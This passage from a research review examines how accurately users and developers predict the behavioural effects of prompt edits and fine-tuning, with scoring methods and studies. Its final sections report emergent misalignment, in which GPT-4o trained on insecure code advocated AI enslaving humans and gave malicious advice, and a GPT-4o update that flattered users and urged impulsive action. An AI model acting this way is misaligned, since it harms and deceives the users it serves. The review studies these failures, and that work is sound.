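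*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) uses a prediction target closer to an operator's problem. It measures how much removing each part of a prompt lowers the probability of the original answer, on a scale where 1 means that removal always changes the answer. The paper trains AI models to predict this, but researchers could ask people to make the same predictions. An employee who knows which lines of a system prompt an answer depends on also knows which edits to test.

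### Forecasting a rate before and after a change

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the ideal test, although its forecasters are themselves AI systems. It has more than 5,000 questions, each about a model, a set of examples for fine-tuning it, and a failure such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster reads a sample of the examples and a description of the model, then estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure meaningfully more common. The researchers then fine-tune the model and count how often the failure occurs.

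The forecaster in this procedure can be a person instead of an AI system, and the procedure works for edits to a system prompt as well as for fine-tuning. It tests whether forecasters can tell which changes matter. It only partly tests whether they can predict the direction and size of a shift, because each question specifies a direction and forecasters judge only whether the shift passes a threshold. In a full test, they would predict the shift in percentage points.

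A version that takes less work could use the method of *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which had participants revise a prompt and counted how many of 20 held-out outputs changed. Participants who used a standard interface changed 3.25 outputs on average, and four of them changed none. To test foresight, researchers could ask participants beforehand how many of the 20 outputs would change, and which ones, then compare their predictions with the results.

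### Interviews, think-aloud studies and self-ratings

Testing people's predictions shows when they are wrong but not why. To find out why, researchers can interview operators about changes that surprised them, or run think-aloud studies, in which participants say what they are thinking while they edit a prompt. Both methods can reveal a false belief that no rating scale covered, such as the programmer's belief about .gitignore. They can also reveal whether someone considers that a small edit might matter. But people who know the outcome may wrongly remember having expected it, and people who explain fluently how a model works may still predict its behavior poorly.

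Written reasons are most informative when researchers can compare them with a scored prediction. Hong and Roth found cases in which a participant guessed correctly, then read a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the robot's explanation and switched to a wrong guess. The researchers could identify the detail from the participant's written reason and tell from the score that it had misled them.

Self-ratings are weaker evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) asked participants how strongly they agreed that they could explain why a language model produced one response rather than another. More participants gave a higher rating after using the PatchLens tool than after using an alternative. These ratings measure confidence, and the participants' predictions may not have improved.

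| Design | What the person predicts | Change or fixed state? | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait rating | How strongly one system prompt brings out a trait | Fixed state | None of the three directly |
| Capability forecast | Whether a model will answer a question correctly | Fixed state | None of the three directly |
| Counterfactual simulation | The answer to a changed question | Change, one case at a time | Telling which changes matter, for inputs |
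| Before-and-after forecast | Whether, or how far, a rate will move | Change | Telling which changes matter; direction and size if asked |
| Interview or think-aloud | Nothing, unless the interviewer asks | Either | Knowing that small changes can matter |
| Self-rating | Nothing | Neither | None |

### Scoring the predictions

For trait ratings, Karny and colleagues use the root mean squared error (RMSE). With ratings r₁ to r₆ and reference scores s₁ to s₆ on the same scale, a participant's error is:

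RMSE = √( (1/6) Σₜ (rₜ − sₜ)² )

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. A participant who is off by 0.2 on all six traits has the same RMSE, 0.2, as one who is exactly right on five and off by 0.49 on the sixth. An RMSE also needs a baseline for comparison. If every reference score were 0.6 or −0.6, a participant who left all the sliders at zero would have an RMSE of 0.6 without reading the prompt.

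The RMSE doesn't show whether people expect too much or too little of a trait. Signed bias does, by keeping the sign of each error over N predictions:

Bias = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

A positive value means overestimation. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a bias near zero is compatible with large errors.

An operator can rank cases correctly and still misjudge their levels. Suppose three prompts lead to refusal rates of 20%, 50% and 90%, and an operator predicts 10%, 12% and 14%. The ranking is perfect, but the levels are badly wrong. *Neural Transparency* reports a similar pattern in real data. Ratings correlated with the scores for all 15 trait expressions that the researchers could analyse, although the average level was wrong for 11 of them. Correct ranking is enough for an operator choosing which two of ten edits to test, but deciding whether a refusal rate is acceptable also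 requires accurate levels.

An operator's error in estimating levels is also a poor guide to their error in predicting changes. An operator who always overestimates empathy by the same amount will predict every change in empathy correctly, because the error cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. Another may rate the current prompt perfectly but expect an edit to do nothing when it has a large effect. Fixed-state studies therefore cannot replace studies of sensitivity.

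When people forecast whether something will happen, they can give a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. That baseline is too easy to beat when most changes have no effect. In Chen and colleagues' test set, the failure became more common in about 22% of cases. Always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time, and always answering 22% would score about 0.17 without distinguishing one case from another. Their best forecaster scored 0.134, a much smaller improvement on 0.17 than on 0.25. They therefore also report accuracy on a test set rebalanced so that the failure became more common in half the cases, and a measure of ranking called AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which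 the failure became more common received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Random forecasts would score about 0.5.

An operator's confidence should be measured separately from accuracy, because it affects what the operator does next. Suppose two operators each judge ten edits and are right about seven. One states 70% confidence every time and the other 99%. The first has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) and the second 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% throughout. The second operator is also the one who will release an edit without testing it. Carlini's game gives players this kind of feedback. One player learned from the results page that the same accuracy would have earned a better score with much less confidence.

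The way a study measures confidence limits what it can show. In their 2026 trial, Karny and colleagues asked for general ratings of predictive ability before and after the whole experiment, so researchers cannot match the ratings to particular predictions. Hong and Roth asked for a rating after each prediction and found that explanations raised mean confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Because these ratings aren't probabilities, the data show that confidence rose more than accuracy, but not how overconfident people were.

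### Four edits and three operators

Even a test that asks operators to predict changes can mislead if it reports only their average error. In a hypothetical example, four edits to a system prompt change a model's refusal rate by 0, +2, +40 and −1 percentage points. A change of at least 10 points counts as large. Operator A expects no edit to change the rate. Operator B expects every edit to raise it by 20 points. Operator C expects the third edit to raise it by 25 points and the fourth by 20.

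| | Actual shift | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Edit 2 | +2 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Edit 3 | +40 | 0 | +20 | +25 |
| Edit 4 | −1 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Mean absolute error | | 10.75 | 19.75 | 9.5 |
| RMSE | | 20.0 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| Signed bias | | −10.25 | +9.75 | +1.0 |
| Large shifts foreseen (hits) | | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| False alarms | | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

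A and C have almost the same mean absolute error, although A missed the only edit that mattered. A's score benefits from the three edits that did little, and would improve further if the researcher added more like them. RMSE separates A from C but gives A and B similar scores, even though A expects no edit to matter and B expects them all to. C's bias is close to zero because an underestimate of 15 points and an overestimate of 21 nearly cancel.

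Hits and false alarms show the difference directly. With time to test two edits, C would have tested the third and fourth, finding the large shift and wasting one test. A would have seen no reason to test anything, and B's predictions give no reason to test one edit before another. However, one hit is weak evidence, because anyone who picks two of the four edits at random has an even chance of including the third. A convincing study would need many large shifts. If these are rare, the researcher has to look for them and include more than an operator would normally see.

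### The reference standard

All these scores depend on the answer key being right. The most direct key is observed behaviour over many runs, and its main problem is noise. Levy and colleagues ran their model ten times on each prompt and on each shortened version. With ten runs, an estimate of a rate near 50% is typically off by about 16 percentage points. They reduced the noise by keeping only prompts for which the original answer appeared in at least 70% of runs. But this also removed the cases in which the model was most undecided, where a small edit may well have the largest effect.

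Detecting a small shift takes far more runs than detecting a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 3,800 independent runs of each version. For a rise from 10% to 50%, about 20 are enough. In the four-edit example, a test with a modest number of runs could confirm the third shift but not distinguish the second from zero, so it would be unfair to mark anyone down for missing the second.

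Researchers can reduce noise by using the same cases before and after a change. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) replayed conversations with one of the user's messages rewritten, and checked whether the assistant's next turn contained a particular conversational move. An exact McNemar test uses only the pairs in which the move appears in one version but not the other. If 30 of 200 conversations gain the move and 10 lose it, the shift is 10 percentage points. The test's p-value is the probability that 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, which is about 0.002.

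Even with enough runs, researchers may have measured the wrong behavior. Chen and colleagues measure each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each sampled 20 times. They count an increase only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. This standard is careful, but it applies to multiple-choice answers. When they removed suspect examples from real training data, the resulting models did better on these questions but showed little advantage in an audit of open-ended conversations. A person who correctly predicted how the model would behave in conversation could therefore be marked wrong.

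#### Ratings by an AI judge

An AI judge's ratings of open-ended replies need checking against people's. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026), for example, takes its behaviour labels from GPT-6 Luna and acknowledges that they lack extensive validation against human annotations. If a judge flags a share h of the replies that really show a behaviour and a share f of those that don't, and neither share changes with the edit, then:

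Measured shift = (h − f) × true shift

A judge that catches 80% of refusals and wrongly flags 10% of other replies would measure a 40-point change in the refusal rate as 28 points. An operator who correctly predicted 40 would be scored as 12 points off. The problem is worse if the edit changes the judge's error rates. For example, an instruction to be brief might make polite refusals harder to recognise, so the measured refusal rate would fall even if the true rate stayed the same.

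#### Scores from a model's activations

The two studies of trait ratings avoid judging replies by reading a score from inside the model. In the 2026 trial, Karny and colleagues wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts for each trait, for example one asking for empathy and one for its opposite. They ran both kinds on 40 questions, used an AI judge to discard replies that did not show the intended trait, and averaged the activations on each side. The difference between the two averages is a vector v that points from "unempathetic" to "empathetic". To score a chatbot at a given moment, they take its activations a at the last token before it replies and project them onto v:

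s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

In a two-dimensional example with v = (2, 0) and a = (3, 4), the score is 6/4 = 1.5, so the activations extend one and a half times the length of v in the direction of v. The second coordinate of a has no effect. The researchers then rescaled the scores, using the highest and lowest values they could produce with extreme prompts.

The scores were validated on 100 system prompts per trait, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ten at each level from 1 to 10. A straight line relating the requested level to the score explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90) for all six traits. Three people also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average. In the 2025 study, R² ranged from 0.90 for the best trait to 0.34 for hallucination (making things up), so hallucination scores are a poor answer key.

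These checks show that the scores follow what a prompt asks for, but not whether they follow what a reader would see in the replies, since the three raters read prompts. A high R² also doesn't show that a score of zero means neutral, because subtracting 0.4 from every score would leave R² unchanged but alter every participant's error. In addition, a participant who rates empathy +10 probably means "very empathetic", while the top of the researchers' scale is the most extreme value they could elicit. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its coarse rating scale may have made predictions look more extreme than they were. These problems affect levels much more than rankings.

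P224, a participant in the 2026 trial, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 ignored the display of internal scores and judged the replies by reading them, calling the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and rating its empathy at +1, the maximum on the rescaled range. The internal empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. This gap of 1.38 would produce an RMSE of 0.56 even if the other five ratings were perfect. However, Karny and colleagues agree that the replies read as supportive, so P224 may have described the visible behaviour correctly.

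The measured error also depends on when the traits are scored. The researchers told participants to rate each trait after the chat, but didn't say whether to describe the start of the chat, the end or the whole. Another participant, P234, had an error of 0.83 against the average score over the conversation but 0.50 against the score from the system prompt alone.

Karny and colleagues defend internal scores by arguing that a model can be disposed to flatter a user without showing it in its text. This concern is reasonable, and an internal score would be a valuable warning if the disposition later affected what the model did. For P224's chatbot, they would have to show that the negative empathy score predicted that replies would become colder, and did so better than a person reading the conversation. Until then, the predictions of an operator who is responsible for what customers read should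 be scored against the replies.

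## How well do users predict the effect of a prompt?

People who write a system prompt can usually tell whether it will bring out a lot of a trait or a little, but they are much worse at predicting how much. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Karny and colleagues, in which 80 people wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its traits. Other studies show how people generalize from a model's behavior to new cases and how they revise prompts. Participants in those studies were not asked to predict how a model's behavior would change, so the results bear only indirectly on the shop employee's problem.

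### Predicting traits from a system prompt

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were 42 years old on average and did not need any experience with AI. Each wrote at least 100 characters of instructions and then rated each trait on a scale between two opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. About half later saw a chart of the model's internal scores, but everyone had already answered by then, so all 80 sets of predictions are unaided.

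Participants who expected more of a trait generally got more of it. For empathy, the correlation between predictions and scores was 0.68, so the predictions accounted for 47% of the variation in the scores.

This correlation compares prompts written by different people. Someone who asks for a warm, patient listener will predict more empathy than someone who asks for a blunt adviser, and both will probably be right. The correlation would be high even if neither could predict which of two drafts of their own prompt would produce more empathy. An operator choosing between edits needs to make that prediction.

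Participants were worse at predicting the level of a trait. The table gives the average error for each pole of each trait, divided by the standard deviation of the errors (an effect size called Cohen's d). A positive number means that participants overestimated the trait.

| Trait | First pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Empathetic: +0.74 | Unempathetic: no significant error |
| Encouragement | Encouraging: +1.19 | Discouraging: no significant error |
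| Sycophancy | Honest: +1.06 | Sycophantic: −0.42 |
| Hallucination | Truthful: +0.98 | Hallucinatory: no significant error |
| Humour | Funny: +1.04 | Serious: −1.82 |
| Formality | Casual: +1.06 | Formal: −0.35 |
| Sociality | Social: no significant error | Antisocial: +0.23 |
| Toxicity | Respectful: −0.29 | Toxic: no activation to compare |

(For "respectful" the paper prints −0.17, but the test statistic beside it implies −0.29.)

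Eleven of the 15 errors are statistically significant, but some overlap because a single rating covers both poles. A participant who expects too much honesty, for example, will tend to expect too little sycophancy. The errors for "antisocial" and "respectful" would not be significant under a stricter threshold that adjusts for 15 tests, but clear errors would remain on six of the eight traits.

Karny and colleagues describe the pattern as an optimism bias, in which people overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones. This fits the results for empathy, encouragement, honesty and sycophancy. It fits less well at the bottom of the table, where participants expected slightly too much antisocial behaviour and too little respect. The largest error was for seriousness, which the researchers class as neutral. It may be more accurate to say that participants imagined a warmer and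 more relaxed character than the scores showed.

Some of this apparent error may come from the scales. The coarse ratings left only five steps on each side of neutral and may have exaggerated participants' predictions, so the researchers suggest that future studies give each pole its own scale from 0 to 10. Exaggeration could explain why participants seemed to expect too much empathy and honesty, since people want those traits in an emotional-support chatbot. It can't explain the result for seriousness, because it would have raised those predictions, and they were too low. A badly placed zero point could explain that result, because if any prompt about emotional support scores as somewhat serious, every participant will appear to have underestimated seriousness.

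Prompt length also distorts the scores. While calibrating them, Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts received more extreme scores than longer prompts with equivalent content, so a participant could seem to overestimate merely because they wrote a long prompt. The first study's model, Llama-3.2-3B, was also a poor choice. Karny and colleagues found that it and other small models behaved inconsistently in conversation, so they used a larger model for their 2026 trial. Participants without a display still had an RMSE of about 0.6 to 0.7 in that trial, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the errors are not limited to the smaller model.

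### What seeing the scores changed

In the 2025 study, 42 participants saw the chart of internal scores before they chatted, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Both groups had ten minutes to chat. Karny and colleagues expected the chart to encourage revision, but it made no measurable difference. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with the chart and 1.58 without it, so both groups averaged less than one revision per person. The finished chatbots had similar scores on every trait, and the two groups felt equally able to predict unintended behaviour.

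Both groups also said they had arrived at the character they wanted, giving average ratings of 6.21 out of 7 with the chart and 5.97 without it. If the scores are right, people who had misjudged most of the traits were satisfied with the result, and an operator in that position has no reason to look further.

The groups differed only in their trust in the chatbot, which participants who had seen the chart rated at 5.60 out of 7 and the others at 5.13 (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and the group with the chart had already been slightly, though not significantly, more trusting before the chat. The change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ between the groups. Participants liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 and their wish to use it again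 at 6.05, but a tool that people like and trust could make an operator less careful if it doesn't improve their predictions.

The null results are also limited. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. People who saw the chart did not feel better at predicting, but the study can't show whether their predictions improved, because nobody repeated their trait ratings after seeing it.

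Participants' written comments describe both underestimating and overestimating how much a change to a prompt would affect the chatbot. The participant whose chatbot changed more than anticipated added that it was "hard to do small tweaks." Another participant, in the group without the chart, stopped revising the prompt after a few changes and complained that the chatbot had not followed it closely.

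### Generalising from one answer

Operators usually base their expectations of how a system will respond on cases they have already seen it handle. Vafa and colleagues call the rule people use to generalize from those cases the human generalization function, and they measured it by asking people to revise an estimate after seeing one answer.

To estimate the function, the researchers drew 16,347 questions from 79 test sets for language models, on subjects from law to tracking objects. Respondents on Prolific had to pass two comprehension checks, and each judged 15 pairs of questions. The researchers collected the judgements in seven stages to help them find pairs that would change people's beliefs. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, and took most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. The seven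 stages produced 18,480 judgements. The researchers added 492 test pairs, each judged by at least eight people.

The judgements were fairly predictable. Given one test pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise a belief after a wrong answer (an average predicted chance of 46% for random pairs) than after a right one (32%). If the same holds for operators, a bad reply after an edit will be more likely to change their beliefs than a good one.

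#### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people consider easier. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable calculus problems concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it all three kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model gets a third of its problems wrong and the first gets none wrong, even though the second can do more kinds of mathematics.

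The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to stand in for people's beliefs. They scored how well those beliefs matched each model's actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57 out of 1. When they assumed a cautious user, who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of a correct answer, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored best (0.392).

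The reversal is small and based on 500 sampled pairs and simulated beliefs. For the cautious user, the score gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one, so it mostly measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. On that reading, people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being correct, and Alpaca's about 61%. The result is good evidence that people are overconfident about the mistakes of both weak and strong models, but much weaker evidence that this overconfidence grows with capability.

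Those eight models are now outdated, but one of the failures in the paper is still instructive. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked a player's position through a series of swaps in a football match, then failed a nearly identical question with some of the positions changed. Survey respondents who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would answer the second question correctly. They expected the small change in the input to make no difference.

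#### What has followed

Later work suggests that people base such expectations on what they and other humans would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) ran a laboratory experiment on economic decisions about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. Participants made each choice for themselves and, with money at stake, predicted what a generative AI system would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, their average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to the system's. Their predictions also correlated highly with their own choices, so people who would take a gamble themselves tended to expect the system to take it.

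This is a stronger test than the trait ratings in one respect, because it compares people's answers with the system's observable choices and needs no conversion between scales. As in the work on generalisation, though, nobody had to predict how a different instruction would change those choices.

Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change with experience of the models, and there are signs that this has happened. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect, more fragmentary and less polite. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving it implicit. Šekrst and Karlić infer that users have updated their beliefs about how much a model can work out for itself. That is plausible, but they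 did not ask users to make predictions, and the people who shared conversations in 2025 may differ from those who did so in 2023.

### How people revise prompts

How people revise a prompt gives some indication of what they expect it to do. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise trying to design prompts for chatbots. Participants drew general conclusions from single examples, expected the model to act like a human, and failed to test their chatbots across the range of situations the chatbots would encounter. The study did not score predictions, so it gives no error rate, and it predates current models.

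Relying on single examples causes problems with any model. A prompt that fails in one conversation out of five will pass a single test 80% of the time, so someone who stops at the first good reply will usually miss the problem. Even three tests in a row will all pass about half the time. Users' reliance on single examples is compatible with the finding that most pairs of questions leave beliefs unchanged, because people may ignore an answer that looks irrelevant and still read far too much into one that looks relevant. *What's the Difference?* (2025), which is about helping users see what a prompt or model change has done, mentions that an edit can also trigger unintended outputs, which a test of the intended effect will not reveal.

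Employees of a technology company behave similarly. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (Desmond and Brachman, 2024) covers 57 editing sessions, with 1,523 edits in total, from an internal IBM platform in 2023. The employees used models such as Llama 2 for tasks including generating code, answering questions and extracting information. The median session lasted 39 minutes. The median gap between prompt versions was 32 seconds, which is long enough to read a reply or two but too short to check an edit against many cases.

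The most common kind of edit was one that kept the meaning the same or similar. The researchers labelled every edit, sometimes with more than one label, and applied this one 602 times. They applied the label for a changed meaning 306 times. Some of the rewordings were as slight as a different capital letter or punctuation mark, or a numeral in place of a written number. (The two researchers agreed on only 70% of labels in a sample that both of them coded, so the counts are approximate.)

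The employees evidently thought rewording was worth trying, but Desmond and Brachman did not measure how each edit affected the output, and nobody recorded what the employees expected. A person who rewords a sentence may expect a specific effect or just be trying things out.

Reversals are the clearest signs of failed expectations. About 11% of edits undid or restored an earlier one. Employees reversed 8% to 9% of their edits to the task description, but 25% of their edits to instructions about length and 40% of those to instructions about what to do when the model lacks necessary information. Desmond and Brachman suggest that these edits may have had little effect, or an unexpected one. The 25% figure has some relevance to the shop employee's "Keep replies brief and friendly", which is partly an instruction about length. However, employees edited the instructions about length and missing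 information less often, and a reversal may also be a deliberate comparison between two versions.

Many employees also made it hard to learn from their edits. In 22% of cases they changed several things at once, and about one edit in five came with a change to a setting or to the model. If the output improved, they could not tell which change was responsible. They may well have credited the wrong one and relied on that belief when writing the next prompt.

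Rewording can also distract people from a change that would help. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether beginning programming students struggle to get working code from language models because they lack technical vocabulary or because they do not understand how much information the model needs. The researchers altered the vocabulary in the students' prompts and found that information content mattered rather than the choice of terms. Students who got stuck were often making trivial edits to prompts that lacked necessary information.

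These students overestimated the effect of a prompt's wording and underestimated the effect of its content. This shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because restructuring a sentence sometimes changes a model's answers considerably. But the finding is in tension with the trend towards leaving more out of prompts. A user who has learned that models can fill in gaps may be right to rely on this for everyday requests, but may wrongly expect it to work for a task in which the missing detail decides the outcome.

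### From lay participants to professionals

None of these studies asked clinicians, analysts or software teams to predict the effect of a rewording and then scored the predictions. The IBM data come closest to professional work, but they were anonymous, and Desmond and Brachman could not separate experienced prompt writers from beginners. The security analysts who rewrote their assistant's system prompt kept more of its drafts afterwards, which suggests that the change had the effect they wanted but doesn't show that they predicted it. Participants in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) faced a common difficulty in analysts' work. Over several rounds, they revised the rules a model used to label data, with no correct labels to check against. People in this position can see that a new wording has changed the labels, but not whether the labels have improved, so a mistaken belief about the wording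 can persist through any number of revisions.

The evidence suggests that lay participants do best at ranking, but the test was easy, because a person who writes "be warm" needs little insight to predict warmth. Professional operators often worry about behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, such as an unwarranted refund or a missed warning sign. Good ranking of requested traits is weak evidence that operators can rank edits by those risks.

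In both trait-rating studies, people misjudged how a system behaves under a single configuration, though the size of their errors is uncertain. People tend to err by expecting a system to be what they asked for or to do what they would do themselves. It remains unclear whether they generally expect too much or too little from an edit, since the comments and editing histories contain examples of both.

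Lay participants are reasonable stand-ins for users who build their own chatbots, because they are similar people doing a similar task. They are also fairly close to the shop's employee, who has no training in AI but has months of customer conversations to learn from. The comparison is weaker for supervising professionals. A clinician will recognise a bad answer that a lay participant would accept, which helps after a change has taken effect but may not help in predicting the effect. If professionals also predict from their own choices, a clinician with firm views about a case might be more likely than a lay person to assume that the system will share them. No study has tested this, and regular feedback from real cases could equally make professionals more accurate. The lay results identify errors worth looking for in professionals, but can't be used to estimate their size.

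## Do experts and developers foresee the effects of their own changes?

Unlike lay participants, developers can inspect the training data, compare a new version with the old one and run thousands of tests before a release, but they have still released changes whose effects surprised them. The evidence comes from laboratory research on fine-tuning and from accounts that companies published after something had gone wrong. Neither source includes scored predictions by developers, so their calibration error can't be compared with that of lay participants.

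### A narrow flaw with broad effects

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then wrote flawed code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests, as intended. But it also told users that AIs should enslave humans, and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Such replies made up 20% of its answers to eight open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

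The 20% figure is high partly because the researchers selected questions that brought the behaviour out. Owain Evans, the paper's last author, told Filan (2025) that the rate was 6% on a separate set of questions fixed in advance. The rates also depend on scoring by GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. Although the exact rates are therefore uncertain, the model clearly behaved differently from the original.

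The researchers trained three other versions of GPT-4o to find out what caused the effect.

| Version | Training examples | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Flawed code that the user did not ask for | 20% |
| Secure | Sound code for the same requests | Essentially none |
| Educational | The same flawed code, requested for a computer security class | Essentially none |
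| Jailbroken | Replies that accept harmful requests | Essentially none |

The secure version shows that not all narrow training on code has this effect. Evans told Filan that such training might produce misaligned answers 1% or 2% of the time, because it makes a model's answers to unrelated questions more random. The jailbroken version accepted many more harmful requests than the insecure one, which still refused most of them, but otherwise behaved better.

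The educational version is the most instructive for operators. Its training data contained the same replies as the insecure version's, and only the users' stated reason for wanting the code was different. Someone who checked only the replies would have found no difference, but the insecure version became broadly misaligned and the educational version didn't.

#### Why a stated purpose matters

In a talk, Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, offered a tentative explanation. A helpful assistant would rarely slip a flaw into a beginner's code, but a malicious one often would. Training can therefore make flawed code more likely by making the assistant more malicious in general, and nothing in the data pushes the other way. A simple formula expresses the idea:

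P(flaw) = m · P(flaw | malicious) + (1 − m) · P(flaw | helpful)

Here m is the weight the model gives to a malicious character. Suppose the malicious character leaves an undisclosed flaw 90% of the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. To reach a flaw rate of 80% by changing m alone, training would have to raise m to about 0.89. In the educational data, the helpful character would supply the flaw too, because the user asked for it. P(flaw | helpful) is therefore already high, and training doesn't need to raise m.

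This version of the explanation predicts that a model with an m of 0.89 would give misaligned answers far more often than the observed 20% of the time. Evans pointed out to Filan that a malicious character can answer a neutral question without revealing itself, which may explain part of the gap. The model probably also learned a habit tied to coding, since Evans reported that all the models gave more misaligned answers when the researchers formatted the same questions as coding requests.

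That result also makes the educational version less reassuring. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said the misalignment goes away "for the most part" when the user asks for the flaw, with an exception his team calls conditional misalignment. An operator who tested such a model only with ordinary questions could miss this exception.

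#### Could anyone have predicted it?

Evans told Filan that the researchers came across the effect while studying whether models can describe their own learned habits. They asked the model trained on insecure code to rate its own alignment, and it gave itself a low score. Jan Betley, one of the first authors, wondered whether the score was accurate and began asking the model open-ended questions. Evans at first suspected that the training might simply have broken the model.

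In the supplement, the researchers write that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. This is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, since most specialists had probably never considered the question. But operators can also miss an effect because they don't think to check the behaviour that changes.

One referee of the manuscript, then titled *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found the result very surprising. Another argued that it wasn't, because earlier research had found a single direction in models' activations that governs refusal, so one could expect narrow training to remove refusals everywhere. The researchers replied that refusing harmful requests and giving malicious answers to harmless ones are different behaviours, and that their model differed markedly from a jailbroken one. Their reply is convincing, and the theory about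 refusal also doesn't obviously explain why mentioning a security class should prevent the effect. However, both referees already knew the result, and finding a result unsurprising is much easier than predicting it.

The second referee's doubts about practical relevance are more convincing. Few businesses would fine-tune a model on thousands of flawed programs, and a realistic dataset might contain only a small share of bad examples. In their replies, the researchers cite later work by Wang and colleagues, who mixed good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the examples were bad for code, or about 25% for medical advice. A few poor replies among the shop's support transcripts would therefore be unlikely to make its assistant malicious, but a dataset drawn largely from one careless employee might do so.

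Larger and newer models are more susceptible. The same replies report a rate of 48% for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, while the supplement reports almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini. An operator who tested a dataset on a small model first could therefore see no problem and wrongly expect none in a large one. Other datasets do affect small models, so this pattern also depends on the data.

Evans also gave 80,000 Hours an example from a developer's own work. Anthropic trains some models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it can measure how dangerous a model without safeguards could be. According to Evans, these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended and did not know about when it used them. His account is second-hand and includes no rates. Evans ended his 2025 talk by asking whether anyone can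 predict such behaviour in advance, and Chen and colleagues have since tested whether AI forecasters can.

### Training changes with side effects

#### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update adjusted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that this behaviour clearly went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

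The update combined several changes, including new uses of customer feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training teaches the model to increase. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

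Changes can have a joint effect that separate tests do not reveal. If B(0) is the rate of sycophancy before the update, B(a) and B(b) the rates after each of two changes, and B(ab) the rate after both, then:

Joint effect = B(ab) − B(a) − B(b) + B(0)

Suppose that sycophancy appears in 5% of replies at first, in 6% after either of two changes alone, and in 20% after both. Adding the separate effects would predict 7%, so the interaction between the changes accounts for the other 13 points. Five changes have 26 combinations of two or more, and few developers could test them all.

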